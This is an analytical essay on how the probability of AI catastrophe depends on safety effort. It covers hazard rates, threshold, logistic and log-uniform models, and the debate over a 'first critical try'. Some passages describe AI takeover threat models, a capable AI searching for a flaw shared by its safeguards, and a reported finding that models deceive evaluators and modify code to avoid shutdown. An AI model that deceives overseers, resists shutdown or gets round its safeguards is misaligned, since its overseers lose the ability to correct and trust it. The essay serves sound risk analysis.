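# How the probability of AI catastrophe depends on safety effort: models and evidence

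## What does it mean to treat catastrophe risk as a function of safety effort?

The field of AI safety aims to keep AI from causing serious harm. Its researchers work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a system) and testing. Many of them think AI could cause a global catastrophe, but they differ widely on how likely that is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites median estimates of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers, a forecast of 25 percent by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and an estimate of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a research group, if companies develop AI at full speed.

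Those figures concern the level of risk, but a funder deciding whether to pay for another hundred safety researchers needs to know how much they would reduce it. A funder who puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks research could halve it has more reason to pay for research than one who puts the risk at 75 percent and thinks research is useless. The risk curve is the function that gives the probability of catastrophe for each amount of safety effort.

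### Catastrophe and effort

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" for several different events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it broadly as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risk, which threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, is a subset of that. Models of safety effort mostly concern existential risk, but they define the event differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and counts only the danger during the takeoff period. This period of rapid progress starts when AI fully automates software engineering, which speeds up AI research, and ends when AI surpasses top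 human experts. A curve relating safety effort to the probability of one of these events over one time span can't simply be applied to another.

Safety effort means the resources people devote to making AI safe. Gan measures it in computing power, because safety research uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or train stronger models. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) measures annual spending as a share of GDP. Others count researchers.

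Whatever unit is used to measure effort, the effort counted has to cover the same problem as the risk. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a critique of quick estimates that multiply a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, describes the common mistake of using the importance of a broad problem but counting only a narrow kind of work on it. For AI, that would mean taking the whole risk of catastrophe but counting only the people whose job title includes "alignment". This would undercount the people already working on the problem and overstate the value of adding another researcher. The same critique expresses doubt that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents down to about zero. The risk that would remain however much people spent is the floor risk.

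### What a claim about doubling assumes

Someone who says that doubling safety funding would cut the risk by a tenth has assumed part of a risk curve but left much of it open.

The claim that doubling safety spending would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth is ambiguous. If the risk is 20 percent, a relative cut of a tenth leaves 18 percent, while a cut of ten percentage points leaves 10 percent. Even on the relative reading, the effect of further spending depends on the shape of the curve. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling reduces the risk by the same amount, so a second doubling lowers it from 18 to 16 percent. If returns are linear, the second doubling lowers it to 14 percent, because it adds twice as much money as the first. The claim also doesn't tell us what a 5 percent increase in spending would achieve. It might produce a proportionate share of the reduction, or none until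 spending has fully doubled.

Estimates of the value of a safety career depend on assumptions of this kind. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumed that each doubling of cumulative research lowers the risk by 5 percent of its current value. The figure comes from a forum comment suggesting 5 to 10 percent, and Hazem acknowledged that nobody has measured it. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one extra career averts 49 millionths of existential risk on a logarithmic curve and 10 millionths on a straight line, although other inputs also differ between the two calculations.

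### Slope and elasticity

Two measures describe how steep a risk curve is at a given point. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years and faces a 20 percent risk, and another 100 researcher-years would lower the risk to 19.6 percent.

The marginal value of effort is the fall in probability from one more unit, which is the slope of the curve. In the example it is 0.4 percentage points divided by 100, or 40 millionths per researcher-year. The elasticity of risk is the percentage fall in risk from a one percent rise in effort. Effort rose by 10 percent and risk fell by 2 percent of its value, so the elasticity is 0.2. (Strictly, both measures apply to very small changes; these are averages over the step.) A simple formula connects them:

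marginal value = elasticity × risk ÷ effort

With the numbers above, 0.2 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000 gives 0.00004, the same 40 millionths. If the field had already put in 10,000 researcher-years, with the same risk and elasticity, one more would lower the risk by only 4 millionths. People who agree on how responsive the problem is can therefore disagree tenfold about the value of joining the field if they count past effort differently.

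Elasticity is closely related to tractability, a measure used in choosing between causes. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the percentage of a problem solved per percentage increase in resources, and its baseline is a 10 percent chance of solving the problem per doubling of resources. Elasticity instead measures progress as a percentage of the remaining risk. Once a field has cut a 20 percent risk to 2 percent, removing one more percentage point solves a twentieth of the original problem but halves the remaining risk.

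Under these definitions, the curve need not slope downward. In the comments on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialize, which sped up its development. In Gan's model, by contrast, safety research can only lower the danger or have no effect.

### Running totals and yearly flows

Some safety effort produces lasting knowledge. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on prioritising research, observes that the solution to a knowledge problem usually keeps providing benefits whenever anyone uses it. The natural measure of this kind of effort is the running total, or stock. Gan's model treats safety knowledge as a stock, so a method learned this month lowers the danger from every later AI model. The stock can lose value if methods that work on one generation of AI fail on the next.

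Other safety effort, such as monitoring, reduces risk only while it continues. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, society gives up some consumption at each moment in exchange for safety, and if it stopped, the risk would immediately return to its unprotected level. Recurring costs also scale differently. Testing wastewater for new pathogens, to use their example, costs the same whether it covers one biological experiment or many, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

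The distinction between total and annual effort changes what "doubling funding" means. Suppose a field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years and adds 100 a year. Doubling the budget for one year brings the total to 1,200 instead of 1,100, which is 9 percent more, or about an eighth of a doubling. If each doubling of the total removes a tenth of the risk, the extra funding removes about 1.3 percent of the risk, not 10 percent. Confusing the total with the annual budget does little harm when a field grows steadily, because both then grow at the same rate, as Cotton-Barratt's equations show, but it causes a large error for a one-off grant.

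### From hazard rate to probability

When danger is spread over time, a single probability is awkward to work with, and most formal models use a hazard rate instead. This is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. (Risk managers also use "hazard" for any potential source of harm, which is a different idea.) Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, written *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is

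P = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, which the formula converts to a catastrophe probability of about 11 percent. The result is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard matters only if the world has survived the earlier months. Calculating month by month gives a survival chance of 0.99^12, or about 0.89, which agrees with the formula.

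The hazard H and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal when risk is low, but H is much larger when risk is high. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386. Safety work that halves this hazard to 0.693 lowers the probability to 50 percent, a cut of only a third. Starting from H = 0.12, the same halving lowers the probability from 11.3 to 5.8 percent, a cut of almost half. Comparing two claims about how much research "cuts risk" therefore requires knowing whether each refers to the hazard or to the probability.

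The formula also implies that if the hazard rate stays at any fixed level above zero, H grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, which requires the world to keep getting safer.

### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in a vulnerable condition. Asteroid strikes are the standard example. For AI, state risk is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, since something could go wrong in each additional month. Transition risk, sometimes called step risk or step hazard, comes from moving to a new level of technology, such as training a model whose properties nobody yet knows.

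Suppose AI at its current level carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the advance to the next level adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard, H, whenever it happens. If developers advance after 12 months, H is 0.22 and the probability of catastrophe is about 20 percent. If they wait 24 months and learn nothing in the meantime, H is 0.34 and the probability is about 29 percent. The delay doubles the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. A permanent halt would avoid the 0.10, but the 0.01 a month would keep accumulating. Whether delay lowers risk therefore depends on what safety research accomplishes during it.

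Dividing the danger from AI between the two kinds is a matter of judgement. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first artificial superintelligence as a transition risk. Cumulative risk would jump and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the superintelligence could prevent others. Gan's scenario splits the full-speed danger equally between the two kinds, which is a modelling choice. Transition risk may also depend on speed. Gan assumes that it does not, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a parameter that lets several advances at once be more or less dangerous than the same advances in sequence.

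### Two reasons for a smooth curve

Most published risk curves are smooth. This may be because each piece of safety work removes a little danger. Alternatively, risk may fall abruptly at a level of effort nobody can locate in advance, and the curve is smooth because it averages over the possible levels.

The second idea comes from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which assumes that a problem has some difficulty D and is solved completely once total effort reaches D, but not at all before then. Because D is uncertain beforehand, the estimated probability of success rises gradually with effort instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a known point.

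The two cases can produce identical curves, as with a 20 percent risk that 2,000 researcher-years would certainly eliminate. In a gradual world, each researcher-year removes 0.01 percentage points. In an abrupt world, D is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2,000, so each researcher-year has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the one that removes all 20 points. With 1,000 researcher-years, the forecast risk is 10 percent in both worlds.

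The two worlds stop being equivalent once work begins. After 1,000 researcher-years, the gradual world has a risk of 10 percent. The abrupt world has a risk of either 0 or 20 percent, and if people can see that the problem is still unsolved, it is 20. But they have also learned that D lies in the remaining 1,000, so the next researcher-year is worth twice as much as the first one was. Evidence about D is valuable too, but *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that treating difficulty as known can greatly overstate the value of work.

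The Global Priorities Project has in mind one-off problems, such as answering a research question, rather than known tasks repeated many times, where costs are fairly predictable. AI safety plausibly includes both. Checking each new model for a list of familiar faults looks like a repeated task, while finding a way to align systems far more capable than people looks more like a one-off problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that assuming logarithmic returns is essentially a statement of ignorance, and that returns turn out to be logarithmic for a much smaller class of problems. The commenter gives the example of the COVID vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million would predictably have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. So the smoothness of an expert's risk curve is, on its own,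 poor evidence that safety research makes steady progress.

### The main families of curve

In a threshold model, effort does little until it reaches a required amount, after which risk falls sharply. Models of unknown difficulty treat that threshold as uncertain over a wide range, and often imply logarithmic returns to effort. Under exponential reduction, each further unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk above the floor. Growth models tie safety spending to society's wealth, so the hazard rate can rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich enough to give up consumption for safety. In the last family, the effort required rises with the AI's capability, so safety work that was enough for one generation of AI may be too little for the next.

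## What if safety work pays off only once it passes a threshold?

In the simplest threshold model, the risk of catastrophe stays constant until safety effort reaches the difficulty D, then drops all at once. Suppose, for simplicity, that D is known to be 2,000 researcher-years, and that the risk is 20 percent before a field reaches it and 1 percent from then on. A field that has put in 1,000 researcher-years would not reduce the risk by adding another 100, or even another 900. Only the last researcher-year needed to reach D has any marginal value, and it lowers the risk by the full 19 percentage points.

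The average benefit per researcher-year is misleading here. Dividing 19 points by 2,000 researcher-years gives 95 millionths each, but a funder who pays for 500 researcher-years gets either the full 19 points or nothing, depending on what everyone else pays for. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of a proof that needs 100 steps. If nobody ever finds the last step, completing the first 99 is worth far less than completing all 100. By contrast, when giving cash to people in extreme poverty, each 1 percent of progress is worth about as much as the one before.

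Cotton-Barratt qualifies this in a comment on the same post. On an all-or-nothing problem, extra work often makes the solution arrive sooner, so early work has some value even when the field is far from D. The main exception is a problem with a deadline. AI safety may well be one, because developers need a method for aligning a powerful system before they switch it on.

### The logistic curve

A logistic curve is a more gradual kind of threshold. It is S-shaped, almost flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Each unit of effort multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by the same factor. If p is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, the risk is 1 − p and the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), so a 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4.

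Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger from advanced AI, set out the idea in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue in which an investor asks a security expert to help a startup. The startup's drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets, and its chief has given no thought to how someone might trick them. The expert puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0 percent. By contrast, the expert says that it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise a project's chance from 15 percent to 30 or 80 percent.

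A fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that second project's chance of success from 15 to 47 percent, a gain about 80,000 times larger than the startup's. But this comparison can understate the value of early work. Suppose the startup made ten fivefold improvements in a row. Its chance of success would be only 1.5 percent after the sixth, then 7 percent after the seventh, 28 after the eighth, 66 after the ninth and 91 after the tenth. Judged by these percentages, the first six improvements would seem wasted, but each of the ten multiplied the odds by five, and the last four would have achieved almost nothing without the first six.

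In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, Yudkowsky makes a claim closer to a pure step. He writes that practically all of the difficulty is in getting away from near-certain death, and that people could then probably get the risk below 5 percent with "only slightly more effort". A logistic curve supports this only from a very low starting point. Raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 99, and raising it from there to 95 percent multiplies them by another 19. If each doubling of the odds takes the same effort, the second stage takes about 64 percent as much effort as the first, which is too much to count as "slightly more". If the chance starts at one in a million, the second stage takes about a fifth as much effort as the first.

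The claim that each doubling of the odds takes the same amount of extra effort is a large assumption. If each doubling requires a doubling of total effort instead, the odds are proportional to effort and p = E ÷ (E + k), where E is effort and k is a constant. That curve is steepest at the start and flattens from there, so the first researcher-year is the most valuable. Thinking in odds therefore doesn't produce a threshold unless there is also a reason why early work achieves so little.

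### Counting progress in log-odds

In 2022 Yudkowsky, who by then thought human survival very unlikely, proposed that people measure safety work by what it adds to the log-odds of survival. The log-odds, written L, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On this scale the logistic curve becomes a straight line. Doubling the odds adds the same amount whatever the starting odds, so a project can make measurable progress even if the chance of survival rounds to zero before and after it.

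To see what a gain in log-odds does to the probability, turn the formula around and take the slope:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

dp/dL = e^(−L) ÷ (1 + e^(−L))² = p(1 − p)

A small gain in log-odds therefore raises the probability of success, p, by p(1 − p) times that gain. The multiplier is 0.0099 when p is 1 percent and 0.25 when p is 50 percent, about 25 times as large. The ratio is somewhat smaller for bigger steps. Doubling the odds adds 1 percentage point to a 1 percent chance and 17 points to a 50 percent chance.

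| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Chance after the odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 94.7% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.5% |

The multiplier is as small when the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent as when it is 1 percent. Confident optimists and confident pessimists therefore have equally little to gain from a small increase in safety effort, and people who think the outcome could go either way have the most reason to fund safety work.

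That creates a problem for using log-odds to guide spending. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two views, that humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival and that it has a 50 percent chance. If a project would add the same small amount of log-odds on either view, 96 percent of its expected benefit comes from the 50 percent view. Even someone inclined to pessimism should then favor projects that would work if the pessimism is mistaken, but measuring progress in log-odds gives equal credit for gains in either case.

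Yudkowsky answers that people who start reasoning this way tend to go further and assume that the problem is easy. The investor in the 2017 dialogue proposes this, and the expert replies that such assumptions accumulate quickly. Three of them, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, have a 0.8 percent chance of all being true. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejects much of *AGI Ruin* but accepts this point. He argues that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who bet on one particular way for it to be easy will probably pick the wrong one, so maximizing the log-odds is more robust in practice when things look bleak. This is sensible advice against wishful thinking, but it doesn't change the arithmetic for a funder who has weighed both views honestly and wants the largest fall in risk.

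### Why every part might have to work

One reason early work achieves so little comes from computer security, where an attacker needs only one hole. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the expert insists that developers have to make robust every part an attacker can reach, the parts that interact with those, and the parts that interact with those in turn. This takes a lot of work. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code. For a novel project, the expert estimates that security adds at least two years or half the development time, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic.

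Yudkowsky means this to apply beyond software with human attackers. Training an AI system involves optimization, which searches an enormous number of possible states for ones that score well. Like an attacker, this search can find states the designers never considered. *Security Mindset*, a short description of this way of thinking, recommends basing arguments for a system's security on as few assumptions as possible, since "each assumption is an additional chance to be wrong".

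Suppose a safety scheme has five parts, all of which must work, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of working. The scheme then works with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If researchers raise every part to 90 percent, it works with probability 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If they improve the parts one at a time, the scheme's chance of working rises from 3 percent to 6, 10, 18, 33 and then 59 percent. The first improvement adds 2.5 points and the fifth adds 26, although both take the same effort. Returns to effort therefore increase, and with more parts the early improvements add even less.

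The calculation holds only if the parts fail independently. If they all work or all fail together, five parts at 50 percent give a scheme that works half the time. Yudkowsky's story looks more like the case where the parts work or fail together. The drones are insecure throughout because the man in charge doesn't look for flaws, and the expert thinks the project would need a founder who does. That one change would improve every part at once. It may be very hard to bring about, as the expert insists, but that would be because the skill is scarce, not because many small chances have to be multiplied.

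### Why there may be no second attempt

The second argument for a threshold is that people can't rely on trial and error with very capable AI. Most engineers don't need every part to work the first time, because they can test a design, watch it fail and fix it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough that a misaligned one would kill everybody, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

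Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, defines the critical try more precisely as the first moment when AI has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. A single AI might have this ability, or a group of AIs might if they coordinated, or many AIs might disempower people by seeking power separately at around the same time. He thinks people can avoid the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one system. The other two are harder to avoid once AI does much of the world's work, including guarding against other AI.

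The five-part scheme's chance of working depends heavily on whether failures can be repaired. Suppose each part still has a 50 percent chance of working, and every failure is survivable and reveals one faulty part, which engineers then fix for good. Without repairs, the scheme works 3 percent of the time. With time for one repair, it works if at most one part is faulty, which happens 19 percent of the time. The figure rises to 50 percent with two repairs, 81 with three, 97 with four and 100 with five, even though the original parts are no more reliable.

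Suppose one of the five parts shows its faults only when an AI is able to take over. Engineers can test and repair the other four as often as they like, but the scheme still can't do better than 50 percent. This is the core of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare testing a weak AI to testing whether a colleague would make a trustworthy dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still beat him up. A weak AI may behave well because misbehavior wouldn't succeed. *AGI Ruin* adds that some problems may not exist in weaker systems, and that one of them, an AI deceiving its developers into thinking it is aligned, could hide others.

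### The case for partial progress

Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try but argues that people can learn useful things before it. He says researchers can build small models of alignment failures, including deceptive ones, and practice on them. He also argues that the possibility of deception hiding later problems barely changes the overall chance of success, because researchers have to solve deception anyway, and once they do, they can see the other problems.

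*AGI Ruin* accepts that weaker systems provide "all sorts of information", so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), one defender of his view says the question is whether people learn enough before the critical try, not whether they learn anything. The two camps disagree about how many parts of the five-part scheme people can test early.

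The computer scientist Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) drew a long exchange on this question. One side pointed out that companies deploy each generation of AI before they build the next, and give it longer and more consequential tasks each time. If models were developing hidden goals, some would act on them clumsily, and everyone would see the resulting failures grow. A catastrophe would then mean that humanity had "many shots and missed them all". A catastrophe without such warnings would require models to conceal their intentions perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else. The other side answered that developers can fix every failure they see and still miss the one that appears only when takeover is possible, since they can't rehearse that situation convincingly. Another participant observed that a machine built in America usually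 works in Australia. A change of setting is dangerous only if it changes something the machine depends on, so it isn't enough to argue that the setting will change.

Both camps cite the Apollo program. Carlsmith notes that the moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from similar but lower-stakes work. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, discusses the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced its probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, made worse by a pure-oxygen cabin. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA could learn from the fire only because it understood every component and already had a rocket that almost worked. They say AI companies respond to bad behavior by retraining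 until it becomes rare, without finding the cause. On either view, lessons from low-stakes tests can carry over to high stakes if people understand the system well enough, but it is doubtful whether anyone understands AI systems that well.

Partial progress can also reduce risk when safeguards overlap. If five safeguards each work half the time, independently, and any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe, all five fail together only 3 percent of the time. If all five had to work, the chance of failure would be 97 percent. When one is enough, the first safeguard removes 50 percentage points of risk, the second 25 and the fifth about 3, so returns diminish from the start. Christiano makes a similar point when he says that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that several different routes could each succeed.

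The estimated benefit of overlapping safeguards also depends on assuming that they fail independently, which favors optimistic estimates of risk. If there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all five safeguards at once, the total risk is about 13 percent, and adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring it below 10 percent. A capable AI trying to get past its safeguards would look for such a shared flaw.

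### Warning signs and second chances

Partial safety can be worthwhile when failures are recoverable, as they are for banks. A commenter on the 2017 dialogue, who had worked in fraud prevention, pointed out that banks lose some money to thieves every year, reimburse their customers and carry on, without buying all the protection that security experts recommend. Yudkowsky's expert concedes that if software destroys nothing important when it fails, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of resources.

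A comment on *Irretrievability* makes the more general claim that a system becomes unrecoverable when it goes off course faster than its controllers can correct it. *Irretrievability* opens with Viking 1, a NASA lander that operated on Mars for six years. According to the commenter, engineers lost control of it as soon as they lost their only channel for corrections.

Expecting safety work to lower risk step by step therefore means assuming that dangerous faults will appear while AI is still too weak to take over, that people will find their causes and fix them in time, and that the fixes will hold in stronger systems. Only one of these assumptions has to be false for the threshold view to hold. The first has some support. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, co-author of a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), says in IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) that models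 in research settings already deceive evaluators and modify code to avoid shutdown. So at least some forms of deception appear before superintelligence, though an AI's behavior when it really could take over remains untested.

The assumption about repair looks weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that had led to psychosis and suicide. Christiano, despite his disagreements with them, expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* accordingly counts a warning shot, an event that reveals the danger by causing a lesser harm, as successful only if it leads to effective action.

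Warnings can also come early and in writing, yet change little. According to another commenter on *Irretrievability*, at least two people had independently worked out how the type of reactor used at Chernobyl could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities judged a technical fix too expensive for such a risk and had the manuals forbid those conditions instead. But the control system didn't display the figure operators needed to follow this rule. The fix came after the explosion in 1986, whereas nobody would be in a position to make a fix after a successful AI takeover.

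## What if nobody knows how much work alignment needs?

If a problem is known to need 2,000 researcher-years of work, a funder can tell whether a given grant will bring the field's total to that amount. Nobody knows even roughly how much work AI alignment needs, and *How hard a problem is alignment* treats this ignorance as a main reason why experts disagree about the danger. A funder can still estimate the value of extra effort by assigning probabilities to many possible difficulties.

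Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out how to do this in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His examples of problems of unknown difficulty include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. People's estimates of the resources these need could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well.

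### A flat distribution over the logarithm of difficulty

The difficulty D is again an all-or-nothing threshold. Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test of whether D is unknown, which is that no range from X to 10X should contain more than 30 percent of the probability. Probability distributions that pass this test usually form a low, wide hump when plotted against the logarithm of D.

He approximates the hump with a flat-topped box that runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most it could plausibly take. Inside the box, D follows a log-uniform distribution, which means it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

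On the logarithmic scale the box has width ln(y) − ln(x), which equals ln(y/x). The chance that a total effort of z will solve the problem is the share of the box to the left of z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Doubling z always adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction, so every doubling raises the chance of success by the same amount, ln 2 ÷ ln(y/x). In other words, returns are logarithmic. The slope of the curve gives the value of one more unit:

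chance from the next unit = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

This falls as z grows, because one unit is a smaller fraction of a doubling when the total is large.

Suppose D lies between 1 and 1,000 units, where a unit might be 100 researcher-years, and a field plans to do 10 units of work. Its chance of success is ln 10 ÷ ln 1,000, or 1/3. Each doubling of effort adds about 10 percentage points. At 10 units, one more unit adds about 1 ÷ (10 × ln 1,000), or 1.4 points; at 100 units, it adds only about 0.14. If total effort grows by 25 percent a year, the chance of success rises by 3.2 points a year.

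The box in this example is slightly too narrow to pass the 30 percent test, because each factor of ten holds a third of the probability. It would have to span a factor of about 2,150 to pass.

The box only roughly represents anyone's beliefs, which would taper off at both ends. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range. A smooth hump instead of a box gives an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale of effort. One example is p = E ÷ (E + k), whose hump is centered on k. This curve has no slow start on a linear scale, so an S-shaped graph of progress on alignment is evidence of a threshold only if its effort axis is linear.

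### What failure so far implies

The figure of 1.45 points is a forecast from before the work starts. It allows for a one-in-three chance that the first 10 units will solve the problem and leave the next one with nothing to do. If the field has spent its 10 units and can see that it has failed, then D must be above 10. The chance of that was ln(y/z) ÷ ln(y/x), or 2/3, and dividing the earlier slope by it gives

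chance from the next unit after z failed units = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

In the example this is 1 ÷ (10 × 4.61), or 2.17 percentage points. If leaving the problem unsolved carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and solving it removes that risk, the next unit lowers the risk by 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.29 in the original forecast.

This correction applies only if people would have recognized success. They might not in alignment, because good behavior in a weak system is little evidence that the problem has been solved. If nobody can tell whether it has been solved, the forecast remains 1.45 points.

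The formula also behaves oddly near the upper limit of D. The chance per unit falls to 0.27 points at about 368 units, then rises to about 1 point at 900, because someone who is certain that D is at most 1,000 and has failed 900 times has to expect success soon. Most people would instead start to doubt the upper limit.

### The Pareto version

An alternative has no upper limit. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold the same beliefs whether they count effort in hours or in years. That requires a power law, in which the probability density of D is proportional to 1 ÷ D^(1+α). After z failed units, what remains is a Pareto distribution. The chance that D exceeds some larger amount t is (z/t)^α, and

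chance from the next unit after z failed units = α ÷ z

The number α sets how quickly large difficulties become unlikely. If α were zero, the distribution would be log-uniform and would need limits, because its probabilities would otherwise add up to more than 1.

After 10 failed units, a Pareto distribution with α set to 0.217 gives the same 2.17 points as the box. The next doubling of work then has a 14 percent chance of success under the Pareto distribution, no matter how many units have failed, but under the box that chance rises from 15 percent after 10 failed units to 30 percent after 100, because fewer possibilities remain.

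Cotton-Barratt took the idea from Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* (2013), they were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much further there was to go, not when AGI would arrive. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* later used a related method, which starts from the time, researchers and computing power put into AI and updates on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

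Neither α nor y comes from data about alignment. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a very broad class of solved problems, but thinks most people would find it easier to judge an upper limit. He also points out that a Pareto distribution implies a real chance of success at every moment, even when researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution. The distribution also assumes that the problem is solvable.

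### When the problem may be impossible

Replying to a reader of the Global Priorities Project essay, Cotton-Barratt said that to value work on a task that may be impossible, one should estimate the chance, p, that the task is possible, then multiply p by the value the work would have if the task were certainly possible. For alignment, p is probably below 1. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a scale of how hard the problem might be, ends with cases in which alignment is probably impossible in practice.

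Suppose a funder starts with a 20 percent belief that the problem is impossible, and otherwise uses the box from 1 to 1,000. Ten units of failure were certain if the problem is impossible and had a 2/3 chance if it isn't. The belief in "impossible" therefore rises to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3) = 27 percent

The next unit of work is now worth 73 percent of 2.17 points, or about 1.6 points, up from the forecast of about 1.2 before work began. Failure so far has made eventual success less likely but has raised the expected value of the next unit.

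*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this combination with a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67 percent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10 to 17 percent. In the log-uniform model, each doubling of effort is like a drawer because each holds an equal share of the probability.

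| Units spent without success | Chance the problem is impossible | Chance of ever succeeding | Chance the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 11% |
| 100 | 43% | 57% | 17% |
| 500 | 71% | 29% | 29% |

Doublings, unlike drawers, take more work each time. The next one takes 10 units after 10 failures and 100 units after 100, so the value of a single unit falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.25, even though the chance of success over the whole doubling rises. A funder can also stop before the work succeeds. One commenter on the essay imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25 percent chance of being possible and expects to lower that to below 10 percent after a certain amount of fruitless work. The engineer should count only the work up to that point, not all the work needed to succeed.

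### Where logarithmic returns break down

Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which people are very unsure of D and returns still aren't logarithmic. In one, the task includes a known minimum of routine work. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of routine work plus an unknown amount of other work, log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 units. Doubling effort from 500 to 1,000 units then doesn't raise the chance of success, but the next 32 units have an even chance of finishing the task. Alignment would be like this if any solution needed a long program of testing as well as an idea nobody has had yet.

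In the other case, people already know a slow route that is certain to work and takes, say, 100,000 units of work, and they are looking for a shortcut. If D would otherwise have been log-uniform between 1 and 1,000,000, the sixth of the probability that lay above 100,000 moves to exactly 100,000. Returns are logarithmic until then, and the last unit of the slow route raises the probability of success by 17 percentage points.

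The form also fails when the range is narrow. If D lies between 900 and 1,100, the first 900 units have no effect and each of the next 200 is worth about half a percentage point. The whole range is less than a third of a doubling, so "the value of a doubling" has little meaning. The model is then close to the one in which the threshold's location is known.

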